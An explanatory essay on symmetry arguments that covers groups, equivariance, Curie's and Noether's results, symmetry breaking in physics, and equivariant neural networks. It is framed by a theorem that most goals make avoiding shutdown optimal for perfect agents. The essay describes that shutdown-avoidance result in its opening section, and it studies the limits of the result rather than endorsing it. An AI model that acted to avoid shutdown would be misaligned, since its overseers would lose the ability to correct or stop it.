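# What symmetry arguments can and cannot prove about the behavior of trained agents

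## Symmetry, groups and agents: the ideas the argument needs

A symmetry argument reaches a conclusion about a problem without solving it. It starts from a change that leaves the problem exactly as it was, such as exchanging left and right or renaming the parts, and infers that the same change must leave the answer unchanged too. For example, if the six faces of a die are interchangeable, no face can have a better chance than another, so each has a one-in-six chance, and we don't need to compute how the die tumbles. The argument doesn't apply to a loaded die, because its faces aren't interchangeable. *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes symmetry arguments from symmetry principles, which ascribe a symmetry to the phenomena or laws of nature themselves.

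In AI safety, a symmetry argument supports the well-known claim that most goals an artificial agent could have make it best to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for agents that act perfectly in a finite model of an environment. They kept the environment fixed and shuffled the rewards among its situations. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, then in many environments with a shutdown state, at least half of the shuffled versions of any goal, ties aside, make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Roughly, this is because shutdown is a single outcome, while an agent that keeps running can still reach many. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal under most scoring rules, even though most of those rules look nothing like the game's own. "Most" here refers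 to a count of shuffled versions, and the theorem concerns perfect agents. Whether it is relevant to trained agents depends on exactly what has the symmetry.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that sends each item to some item, possibly itself. In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with identical doors at cells 1 and 5, reflection swaps cells 1 and 5, swaps cells 2 and 4, and leaves cell 3 in place. Reflection is a symmetry of the corridor because the corridor looks the same afterwards. Sliding everything one cell to the right is not a symmetry. Whether a transformation is a symmetry also depends on which features are considered. If one door were painted red, reflection would be a symmetry only if color were ignored.

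A group is a set of transformations that includes "do nothing", an inverse that undoes each member, and the result of combining any two members. The standard example in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) is the set of rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, and three more quarter turns undo one. The corridor's group has two members, "do nothing" and "reflect", because reflecting twice returns every cell to its original position. The 120 ways of reordering the five cells also form a group, but most of them separate cells that were neighbors, which will matter once rewards are introduced.

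The orbit of an item is everything the group can turn it into. Under reflection, cells 1 and 5 form one orbit, cells 2 and 4 form another, and cell 3 forms an orbit by itself.

Two further words describe functions. A function is invariant if transforming its input makes no difference to its output. The distance from a cell to the nearest door is invariant under reflection, since cells 2 and 4 both give the answer 1. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. In symbols, for every transformation g in the group and every input x,

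f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The direction of the nearest door is equivariant. It is left from cell 2 and right from cell 4, so reflecting the question reflects the answer. Cell 3 has no nearest door, which causes a problem discussed below. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein illustrate invariance with four rotated copies of the Mona Lisa, which a face-recognition program should identify as the same face. A program that draws an outline around the face would need equivariance instead, because the outline has to turn with the picture.

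### An agent in the corridor

Now suppose an agent is at cell 3 and can step left or right. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP as having five ingredients: a set of states (the five cells), a set of actions (left and right), transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount rate. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

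The reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. Here it is 1 when the agent reaches either door, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Ding explains that a designer uses the reward function to specify what the agent should achieve while leaving open how. Discussions of AI risk often use "goal" for the same thing.

The discount rate, γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no further reward. With γ = 0.9, that chance is ten percent per step.

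A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward. At γ = 0.9, stepping left from cell 2 is worth 1, while stepping right is worth at most 0.81, because the nearest door is then two more steps away. So every optimal policy goes left from cell 2 and, by symmetry, right from cell 4. From cell 3, both directions are worth 0.9. So there are two deterministic optimal policies, one for each direction at cell 3, and infinitely many that choose randomly there.

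Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The policy is now usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, and training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The whole training procedure can also be seen as a function that takes an environment, a reward function, perhaps some recorded data and a stream of random numbers, and returns a policy. This policy may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues accept that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies rarely are.

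For an MDP to have a symmetry, the transformation has to act on states and actions together. Reflection exchanges the cells and also exchanges "left" with "right". Stepping left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, and the reflected step, right from cell 4, leads to cell 5. The MDP has the symmetry g if this matching holds everywhere, for the transition probabilities P and the rewards R alike:

P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(g·s, g·a) = R(s, a),

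where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.

### What an equivariant procedure cannot do

Most of the arguments in this area rest on one short fact. If a procedure f is equivariant, and a transformation g leaves its input x unchanged, then g leaves the output f(x) unchanged as well. The proof takes two lines:

g·f(x) = f(g·x), because f is equivariant;

f(g·x) = f(x), because g·x = x.

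Xie and Smidt (2024) state in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* that an equivariant neural network can only produce outputs with at least the symmetry of its input. They credit the observation to earlier work by Smidt and colleagues.

A deterministic policy takes a cell and returns an action. Reflection leaves cell 3 where it is, so an equivariant policy would have to return an action there that reflection also leaves unchanged. But reflection swaps the only two actions, so no deterministic policy in this corridor is equivariant, even though the corridor is perfectly symmetric. Adding a third action, "stay", makes an equivariant policy possible, but it is useless because the agent stays at cell 3 forever and never earns anything. Real robots have the same problem. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged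 robot that starts from a symmetric stance. A perfectly symmetric policy cannot lift the right front foot to take the first step, because it would have to lift the other feet too.

When the output has to be a number, an equivariant procedure may return a bad compromise. Xie and Smidt's example is the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has two equally deep valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1. A network that is equivariant under reflection and must return a single lowest point can only return 0, which is the top of the hump between the valleys, because 0 is the only number that reflection leaves unchanged.

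In their part of the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt describe two ways to view such a failure. The input may lack information that would determine the answer, such as an "exit" sign on one of the doors. Or all the asymmetric answers may be equally valid, in which case the mistake was to ask for a single one.

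The second view requires care about what counts as the output. Suppose a procedure returns the set of all deterministic optimal policies for the corridor. Reflection swaps the policy that goes left from cell 3 with the one that goes right, so the set stays the same although each member changes. The same is true of probability distributions. A procedure that picks one of the two policies with a fair coin has a symmetric distribution of results, although each result is asymmetric. Someone who watches one trained agent walk to the left door therefore learns nothing about whether the corridor favors the left. Someone who knows that the corridor and the procedure are symmetric can conclude that left and right are equally probable, but cannot say which door the next agent will use.

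This is still a real constraint. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes a network that turns random noise into three-dimensional shapes. The noise has no preferred direction, but the shapes in the target collection share a standard orientation. An equivariant network cannot produce that collection from the noise alone, because its outputs would face every direction equally often. Giving the network the desired orientation as an extra input solves this problem.

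### Four places a symmetry can lie

The word "symmetric" can describe an environment, a collection of goals, a training procedure or the policy that training produces. A proof about one of these does not by itself carry over to the others. Turner and colleagues start from conditions on the environment and a collection of goals, and prove theorems about optimal policies. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, but their proofs do not cover training procedures or trained policies.

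An environment has a symmetry if its transition probabilities do, and for many purposes the rewards must have it too. If the corridor's floor slopes a little, so that steps to the right sometimes fail, the corridor is no longer symmetric. According to *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), real environments are almost never fully symmetric, because the dynamics, motor limits or the reward design usually break the symmetry somewhere, often only locally.

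A reward function can lack a symmetry that its environment has. Even in a perfectly symmetric corridor, reflection turns the function that gives reward only at the left door into the one that gives reward only at the right door. The pair is symmetric under reflection, though neither function is on its own. A collection of reward functions can also have far more symmetry than the environment. Of the 120 ways to reorder the five cells, only "do nothing" and "reflect" preserve which cells are neighbors, but all 120 leave the collection of every possible reward function on five cells unchanged. This would still be true if a wall blocked the middle of the corridor. The left-door reward function has an orbit of size two under reflection and an orbit of size five under all reorderings, with one function for each cell. Turner and colleagues use the larger kind of orbit. The symmetry of a collection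 doesn't determine how probable its members are, and they acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of the reordered rewards than others.

A training procedure is equivariant if mirroring all its inputs mirrors the policy it produces or, where chance plays a part, the distribution of policies. Small details can prevent this. For example, a program that breaks ties by taking the alphabetically first action will go left from cell 3 in both the corridor and its mirror image. The data can also make the result asymmetric, even if the learning algorithm treats left and right alike. *To Augment or Not to Augment* (2025) studies the case where an item and its transformed copy are not equally likely in the training data, as with photographs of faces, which are mostly upright. A symmetric environment does lead to a symmetric result under some conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Using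 Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) guarantees this for methods that start from symmetric value estimates and make no approximation error at any step, but notes that the guarantee does not apply in practical settings.

A robot's symmetry doesn't guarantee that its trained policy is symmetric, so the policy has to be examined separately. A humanoid robot is nearly its own mirror image. Yet Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* that ordinary training produces policies that react inconsistently to mirrored situations, with matching joints on the two sides moving differently. Mittal and colleagues describe four-legged robots that could climb a box backward as well as forward but first turn around, which takes extra time and energy. In their experience, a small asymmetry that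 appears during training tends to grow as training continues. A symmetric policy is also no evidence of a symmetric robot, because an engineer can build an equivariant network for any robot. Mittal and colleagues caution that building in equivariance can hurt performance, since no real robot is perfectly symmetrical.

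## What symmetry proves in physics, and how physical symmetries break

### Curie's principle

The rule that an equivariant procedure can't remove a symmetry from its input resembles an older principle in physics. In 1894 Pierre Curie, studying how a crystal's electric and magnetic properties depend on its structure, concluded that "the symmetry elements of the causes must be found in their effects" (in the translation used in Norton's *Curie's Truism*, 2016). A crystal's properties depend on its lattice, the repeating arrangement of its atoms, so they must have the lattice's symmetries. If a magnetic field also acts on the crystal, they need only have the symmetries that the lattice and the field share. An effect can still be more symmetric than its cause, as when a jagged stone dropped into a pond makes nearly circular ripples.

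Philosophers usually restate the principle for systems that change over time. In *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2004), Earman defends a version with three premises: the laws are deterministic, the laws have a certain symmetry, and the initial state has the same symmetry. It follows that every later state has it too. The proof is the two-line one from the previous section, with the passage of time as the function f. Earman calls the principle "virtually analytic" (true almost by definition), but still finds it useful for tracing an asymmetry to its source. If an outcome is asymmetric, then the initial state was asymmetric, or the laws are, or determinism failed. Usually the initial state was asymmetric, but too slightly to notice until something amplified the asymmetry.

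Norton agrees the logic is sound, but thinks all the content comes from deciding what to call the cause and what to call the effect. Suppose someone throws a ball horizontally. Rotating the scene about the ball's initial direction of motion leaves its initial velocity unchanged, but tips its downward-curving path sideways. The principle fails if the cause is just the moving ball and the downward pull is part of the law. It holds if the cause includes the gravitational field, because the rotation changes the field too. Most physicists would prefer the second description, but Norton knows of no higher rule that requires it.

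His other examples depend on the distinction, also seen in the corridor, between one outcome and the set of all possible outcomes. A radioactive atom can be perfectly round yet eject a particle in one direction. The principle fails if we count that single decay as the effect, but holds if we count the probability distribution over directions. Norton also describes a mass at rest on top of a specially shaped frictionless dome. Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these motions. Here the principle holds if we count the set of all permitted motions as the effect.

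Roberts (2012), in *The simple failure of Curie's Principle*, objects that the standard formulation of the principle is false for time reversal. For example, a weight on a stretched spring is at rest when it is released, so reversing its velocity changes nothing. The law of the spring is also the same forward and backward in time. But a moment later the weight is moving, and reversing its velocity changes its state. The two-line proof fails here because reversing a state and then running it forward is equivalent to running it backward and then reversing it. Reflections, rotations and permutations don't have this problem.

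Norton seems right that Curie's principle can't determine what counts as the effect. But once we specify the state, the law and the outcome, the principle rules out specific possibilities, which is all that a symmetry argument about an agent requires of it.

### Noether's theorem

By Curie's principle, a symmetry of one state carries over to a later one. A theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918 uses a symmetry to prove something less obvious, that a particular quantity never changes.

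The simplest case is a particle of mass m on a line, with position x and velocity v. Its Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

L = ½mv² − V(x).

Adding up L over the whole motion gives a number called the action. The path that the particle really takes makes the action stationary, which means that a slight change to the path, with its endpoints fixed, leaves the action the same to first order. This condition is equivalent to the Euler–Lagrange equation:

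d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

Here ∂L/∂v is mv, the particle's momentum, and ∂L/∂x is the force on it, so the equation is Newton's second law in another form. If L doesn't depend on position, sliding the whole path along the line leaves L unchanged. The right-hand side is then zero, so the momentum stays constant.

With two particles the result is more interesting. Let the potential energy depend only on the distance between them. Each particle pushes or pulls the other, so neither momentum is constant. But shifting both particles by the same amount leaves L unchanged, so

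∂L/∂x₁ + ∂L/∂x₂ = 0,

and adding the two Euler–Lagrange equations gives

d/dt (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂) = 0.

The total momentum is constant whether the particles interact through a spring, gravity or a force nobody has studied yet. Likewise, energy is constant if the action does not depend on when the motion starts. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) proves the general theorem for fields.

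The theorem requires a continuous symmetry, one that comes in arbitrarily small steps, because the proof compares a path with a slightly shifted copy. A reflection has no slight version. As Beekman and colleagues explain, a discrete symmetry can still supply a constant of motion in quantum mechanics, but it does not supply a local current, a record of how the quantity flows from place to place. Shuffling rewards among states is also discrete, so Noether's theorem has no direct use there. (Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, does have conserved quantities when the training loss has a continuous symmetry and the steps are very small.)

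The symmetry must also leave the action unchanged, except for an added term that depends only on the endpoints. A symmetric equation of motion isn't enough. A puck sliding over a uniformly rough table has the same equation of motion everywhere on the table, yet it loses momentum. The Lagrangian above has no term for friction, so the derivation doesn't apply to the puck.

### A ball in one of two wells

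The two-valley curve from the previous section, x⁴ − 2x² + 1, can also serve as a potential energy. For a ball of mass 1, the equation of motion is

acceleration = 4x − 4x³.

Replacing x by −x changes the sign of both sides, so the equation has reflection symmetry. The ball can rest in either valley, at −1 or 1, or on top of the hump, at 0. A ball at rest in the right-hand valley is an asymmetric solution of a symmetric equation. The symmetry guarantees only that there is a matching solution on the left.

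When symmetric laws have an asymmetric solution, physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, at least if the solution is of special interest, such as a state of lowest energy. Earman adds this qualification because asymmetric solutions in general are too common to deserve a name. Some writers have taken spontaneous symmetry breaking as a counterexample to Curie's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that the whole set of solutions retains the symmetry of the laws.

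The resting place at 0 is symmetric but unstable. Near the top of the hump, a ball released at a tiny distance d from the center moves away roughly as (d/2)·e^(2t). If d is one millionth, the ball is 0.1 from the center after about 6 units of time. Making d a million times smaller only about doubles this time, to 13 units, and the ball still ends up on the side where it began. With a little friction, it comes to rest in the valley on that side.

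Earman describes a bead that slides without friction on an upright hoop spinning about its vertical diameter. At low speed, the bead's only stable position is the bottom of the hoop. Above a critical angular speed of √(g/R), where g is gravitational acceleration and R is the hoop's radius, the bottom becomes unstable and a stable position appears on each side. For a hoop with a ten-centimeter radius, the critical speed is about 1.6 turns per second. A bead exactly at the bottom and exactly at rest would stay there at any speed, as Curie's principle requires. Real beads climb one side because they never start exactly at the bottom. Earman says that to explain how often a bead goes left or right, one has to assume a statistical distribution of small initial displacements. The hoop's symmetry doesn't supply that distribution.

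### Why physicists consider infinite systems

In quantum mechanics, a particle can tunnel through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. If the two wells are identical, the ground state, the state of lowest energy, is unique and spreads equally over both. The ground state is therefore symmetric, even though the symmetric state was unstable for the ball.

It is still extremely sensitive. Dauphinee and Marsiglio (2015), in *Asymmetric wave functions from tiny perturbations*, calculated the ground state for two square wells with a high barrier between them. They then lowered the floor of the right well by one fifty-millionth of the barrier's height. The ground-state energy hardly moved, from 5.827034 to 5.827025 in their units, but nearly all the probability shifted to the right well. A simple two-state model reproduces their results:

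P(right) = ½(1 + δ/√(δ² + t²)),

where δ is half the difference in depth between the wells and t is the strength of the tunneling. In this example δ is about seven times t, which puts the particle on the right with a probability of 99.5 percent. The asymmetry is minute compared with the barrier but large compared with the tunneling, and only the comparison with tunneling matters. Doubling the barrier's height made t about 470 times smaller, so a correspondingly smaller asymmetry was enough. *A Flea on Schroedinger's Cat* (2012) compares such a disturbance to a small party that decides which coalition governs in a hung parliament.

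Size can have the same effect as a high barrier. Consider a simplified magnet whose N atoms all point up or all point down, in a weak magnetic field that favors up. Let b be the energy of one atom in the field divided by the typical thermal energy. In equilibrium, the average magnetization, as a fraction of its maximum, is

M = tanh(N·b).

Suppose b is one millionth. With a thousand atoms, M is only 0.001, so the magnet points up and down almost equally often. With ten million atoms, M is practically 1, because the same field now acts on enough atoms to determine which way the magnet points.

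With no field, M is zero for every finite N, so it stays zero as N goes to infinity. If N goes to infinity first and the field then goes to zero, M stays at 1. Beekman and colleagues work this out for a magnet that can point in any direction, and they use the dependence on the order of limits as the mark of spontaneous breaking. The infinite limit gives physicists a sharp definition, since the exact equilibrium of a finite magnet in zero field is always symmetric. *Quantum spin systems versus Schroedinger operators* (2018) adds that the disturbance has to be small from the start and vanish in the limit, because otherwise the breaking is explicit.

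Real magnets are finite, and sources disagree about what this implies for symmetry breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, spontaneous symmetry breaking in quantum physics strictly occurs only in infinite systems, though the entry also cites Fraser's argument that statistical mechanics can characterize it without the infinite limit. *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (2022) concludes instead that, because real systems are finite, all symmetry breaking in nature is, strictly speaking, explicit. Beekman and colleagues regard the limit as an idealization and point out that even fairly small objects settle into stable asymmetric states. Much of this disagreement is over the word "spontaneous". On any of these views, a refrigerator magnet has a definite north pole, and the symmetry of the law doesn't determine where it is.

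### A symmetry with a measured error

In explicit symmetry breaking, the law itself contains an asymmetric term. If the term is small, the symmetry is approximate, and physicists can often calculate the error from treating it as exact.

Isospin is a well-studied approximate symmetry. In 1932 Werner Heisenberg treated the proton and the neutron, the two constituents of atomic nuclei, as two states of a single particle. Eugene Wigner developed the idea and named the symmetry in 1937. If the symmetry were exact, protons and neutrons would have the same mass. The proton's mass is 938.27 MeV (million electronvolts, an energy unit that physicists also use for mass), and the neutron's is 939.57 MeV, about 0.14 percent more. The masses differ because only the proton carries electric charge and because the quarks inside the two particles have slightly different masses.

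Isospin still predicts a good deal about nuclei. A tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons, and a helium-3 nucleus has two protons and one neutron. If isospin symmetry were exact, both nuclei would take the same energy to pull apart. The measured values are 8.48 MeV for tritium and 7.72 MeV for helium-3, a difference of nine percent. Most of this comes from the electric repulsion between the two protons in helium-3, which isospin leaves out.

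But the same small mass difference determines which of the two particles can decay into the other when free. A free neutron can decay into a proton, an electron and a nearly massless antineutrino because it outweighs the proton by 1.29 MeV and an electron needs only 0.51 MeV. Free neutrons last about fifteen minutes on average. Free protons can't decay the opposite way because they are too light. Someone who relied on isospin and ignored the 0.14 percent would get the forces inside nuclei roughly right but would expect protons and neutrons to be equally stable. The reliability of an approximate symmetry therefore depends on the question. As with the two wells, we have to compare the size of the breaking with whatever else affects the answer.

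### The failure of mirror symmetry

Physicists knew from the beginning that isospin was inexact, but mirror symmetry, which they call parity, seemed exact. According to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*, a history by the US standards institute that hosted the decisive experiment, physicists had accepted since 1925 that it holds for every kind of interaction.

Then two particles puzzled physicists because they seemed identical, except that one decayed into two pions and the other into three. The two sets of products had opposite parity, so a single particle could produce both only if its decay violated mirror symmetry. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence and proposed tests. According to NIST, they found plenty of evidence that parity was conserved in many processes, but none of those processes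 involved the weak force, which governs these decays and some forms of radioactivity.

*Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reports one of the proposed tests, which used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits electrons. The researchers cooled the cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. If a nucleus spins about a vertical axis above a mirror on the floor, its reflection spins in the same direction, but an electron that leaves upward leaves downward in the mirror. If the weak force had mirror symmetry, equal numbers of electrons would leave in both directions.

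The team counted electrons with the field pointing up and then down. More electrons came out opposite to the nuclear spin than along it. As the crystal warmed over about six minutes, this difference faded along with a separate measure of the nuclei's alignment. Wu and colleagues also tested a sample in which the cobalt nuclei should not have become cold enough to line up. It showed no large asymmetry, which counts against a stray magnetic effect from the apparatus. They estimated the size of the asymmetry parameter, which can range from 0 to 1, to be at least about 0.7. NIST reports that it turned out to be the maximum possible.

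Of the possible sources on Earman's list, only the law could explain the result. The aligned nuclei had the mirror symmetry, so they couldn't account for it. Chance could explain the direction of any single electron, but not a steady imbalance in the counts. Some of Wu's colleagues at Columbia University soon found the same kind of violation in the decay of muons, heavier relatives of the electron.

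The physicist Wolfgang Pauli had not expected the weak force to violate mirror symmetry. The American Physical Society quotes him as doubting that God was "a weak left-hander". Physicists could still hope that the force obeyed a combined symmetry that reflects space and also exchanges particles with antiparticles. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found that the weak force violates this symmetry as well.

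### What makes the physical arguments strong

Physicists can write down the law whose symmetry they use, and anyone can check whether a transformation leaves the Lagrangian unchanged. They can then test the law for each force separately. Mirror symmetry held in these tests for gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force, but the results were no evidence about the weak force. When a symmetry fails, experimenters measure the size of the violation and theorists include the asymmetry in the equations, as they did for the weak force.

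Even a well-tested symmetry may hold only for an approximate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses "accidental" symmetries, which appear in a theory of low-energy processes because the theory leaves out heavy particles whose effects are small. The deeper theory need not have these symmetries, and more precise measurements or experiments at higher energies can reveal the violation. A simplified model of an agent's environment can likewise have symmetries that the environment lacks, because the model leaves out the details that would break them.

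## Neural networks with symmetry built into the architecture

The designer of a neural network can build in a symmetry by restricting the network's weights, and can then prove that the finished network has it. Physicists, by contrast, have to test by experiment whether a law of nature has a given symmetry.

### A layer with tied weights

A neural network is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Let P be the matrix that carries out some transformation on a list, such as reordering it. For the multiplication by W, equivariance means that

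W·P = P·W.

In other words, W has to commute with every transformation in the group.

The equivariance condition is easy to solve for a layer with two inputs, two outputs and a group that contains only "do nothing" and "swap". Let the rows of the weight matrix W be (p, q) and (r, s). Swapping the inputs before applying W is the same as exchanging its columns, which gives the rows (q, p) and (s, r). Swapping the outputs after applying W is the same as exchanging its rows, which gives (r, s) and (p, q). The two results agree only if r = q and s = p, so W must have the rows (a, b) and (b, a). Each output is then a times its own input plus b times the other input. With a = 2 and b = −1, the input (3, 1) gives (5, −1), and the swapped input (1, 3) gives (−1, 5).

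The swap symmetry reduces four free weights to two. In the five-cell corridor, a layer with one input and one output per cell has 25 weights. Reflection symmetry leaves 13 of them free. Symmetry under all 120 reorderings of the cells leaves two, one shared weight for the connections from each cell to itself and another for the connections between different cells.

The layer's two biases must be equal, and a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately already commutes with the swap. If every layer is equivariant, so is the network. *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (Ravanbakhsh, 2020) proves that a broad class of these networks is universal with just one hidden layer, meaning they can approximate the equivariant functions as closely as one likes. For that class, tying the weights excludes only functions that lack the symmetry.

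### Group convolution

Image-recognition networks shared the same weights across positions long before researchers built rotational symmetry into them. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across an image and records how well the filter matches the image at each position. Shifting the image shifts this record too, except near the edges, but rotating the image does not simply rotate the record, because the filter stays upright.

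Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by turning the filter as well as sliding it. For an image f and a filter ψ, their first layer computes

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y)·ψ(g⁻¹y),

where the sum runs over all pixels y, and g is any combination of a shift and a quarter turn. The output therefore consists of four maps, one for each orientation of the filter. To see that the layer is equivariant, replace the image with a copy transformed by u, whose value at y is f(u⁻¹y), and relabel the pixels in the sum:

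Σ f(u⁻¹y)·ψ(g⁻¹y) = Σ f(y)·ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹y).

When a group element u transforms the input, the layer's new output at g equals its old output at u⁻¹g, so the same values appear in different places. For a layer with four maps, one for each orientation of the filter, a quarter turn of the image rotates each map and moves it to the next orientation. Later layers work the same way but sum over group elements instead of pixels.

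Cohen and Welling's networks set records at the time, with an error rate of 2.28 percent on rotated handwritten digits. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a neural network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure like that of Cohen and Welling's networks.

### Why the guarantee survives training

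None of these proofs depends on the values of the weights. Training can change a and b, but it cannot make the matrix's four entries unrelated. The network is therefore equivariant before, during and after training, whatever the data, loss function or random seed. This is the strongest kind of symmetry result about trained systems, because it applies to the individual trained network, whether or not that network is optimal.

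*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes an exactly equivariant student network, with about 3,500 weights, that learns to imitate an exactly equivariant teacher. In the two-dimensional version, all the training scenes face directions within a 90-degree arc. Because both networks are equivariant, rotating a scene rotates their outputs equally, so the size of the student's error stays the same. The student is therefore as accurate on a scene turned to face backward as on the original, although it never trained on backward-facing scenes.

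The same property prevents the network from using some information in its training data. *To Augment or Not to Augment* proves that if the loss is also invariant, rotating a training example together with its label doesn't change the gradient. An equivariant network trained on mostly upright photographs therefore learns exactly what it would learn from photographs rotated to every angle, and it loses any information that their being upright carried.

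The guarantee is also narrow. A network whose weights are all zero is equivariant, so we can't infer from equivariance alone whether a policy is competent or what it aims at. The guarantee covers only the transformations the designer built in. A robot's policy might respond equivariantly to mirrored camera images, but this is unrelated to the permuted rewards in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Those permutations change the reward function, which a policy network usually doesn't receive as an input.

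### A square that must become a rectangle

An equivariant network's output must have every symmetry of its input, and sometimes that rules out all the correct answers. Suppose a network has to move the corners of a square, at (±1, ±1), to form a rectangle. The corner at (1, 1) has to move by (d, −d) for a wide rectangle or by (−d, d) for a tall one.

Reflection in the diagonal through this corner leaves the square unchanged and the corner in place, but it exchanges the two coordinates of any displacement. An equivariant network must therefore produce a displacement of the form (c, c), along the diagonal. By the square's other symmetries, the remaining corners must move outward or inward by the same amount, so the network can only enlarge or shrink the square. If every training example shows the wide rectangle, the squared error at the corner is

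(c − d)² + (c + d)² = 2c² + 2d²,

which is smallest at c = 0. The best the network can do is return the square it started with, even if no example ever showed a tall rectangle.

In *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020) trained one network to turn a rectangle into a square and another to turn a square into a rectangle. The first learned quickly, but the second failed no matter how long they trained it. The networks represented each corner's displacement as a function over all directions instead of a single arrow. For the failed task, this function had two equally high peaks at each corner, one for each orientation of the rectangle.

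Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, prove that for a finite group, exactly symmetric inputs make up a vanishing fraction of all possible lists of real numbers, but they give several reasons not to ignore such inputs. The proof doesn't apply to graphs, which are discrete. Physical data often favor symmetric configurations. Common nonlinear functions set many numbers inside a network to zero, which can make its intermediate results symmetric even if the input was not.

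Nearly symmetric inputs cause trouble too. Suppose that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most k times as much. Since g·f(x) = f(g·x), it follows that

‖g·f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖g·x − x‖.

Suppose a network with built-in rotation symmetry magnifies differences between inputs by at most a factor of 10. If a quarter turn changes an input by only 0.01, the same turn can change the output by at most 0.1. A network with this symmetry can therefore map a slightly stretched square to a long rectangle only if it is very sensitive to small differences.

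### Ways to choose an asymmetric answer

If only the wide rectangle is correct, the input lacks the information needed to select it, but training can sometimes supply that information. Smidt and colleagues gave the square's corners extra inputs, initially zero, and alternated between adjusting the weights and adjusting these inputs to reduce the error. Because the target rectangle is less symmetric than the square, the gradient of the error can also be less symmetric, and following it can make the extra inputs asymmetric. The extra inputs converged to quantities that distinguish horizontal from vertical, the simplest of which varies as x² − y². The same method recovered the patterns of tilted atom groups in perovskites, a class of crystals.

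If both rectangles are correct and equally common in the data, no missing fact would single out one of them, so the network needs some way to choose. Xie and Smidt point out that merely allowing the weights to depart from exact equivariance doesn't help in this case, because the data as a whole are symmetric and don't favor either one.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a weaker condition, relaxed equivariance. If the input turns by 30 degrees, the output must turn by 30 degrees too, but it may also undergo any transformation that leaves the input unchanged. A network may then turn an upright square into a wide rectangle, and a tilted square into either of the two tilted rectangles. They derive the weight constraints that make a layer satisfy this condition. A common alternative is to add random noise to the input of an unchanged network, but they object that, because of the inequality above,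 a continuous network may need a lot of noise to break the symmetry properly, which could make it generalize worse.

In *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025) require equivariance only of the probability distribution over outputs. Suppose the input is an upright square and the output must be either a wide or a tall rectangle. Their method fixes a standard pose for the square, which rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees all carry onto the input. It draws one of these rotations at random and gives it to an equivariant network along with the square. Turning the square by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged but changes the drawn rotation, so the combined input has no symmetry for the output to inherit. If a draw of 0 degrees leads to the wide rectangle, so does 180, while 90 and 270 lead to the tall one, so each rectangle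 has a probability of one half. Lawrence and colleagues proved that networks of this form, with some additional noise, can represent every equivariant distribution and no others. In their experiments, the method improved models that generate graphs and models of magnetic lattices.

With this repair, the architecture now guarantees only that the distribution of answers to a symmetric input is symmetric, as with the fair coin in the corridor.

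### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

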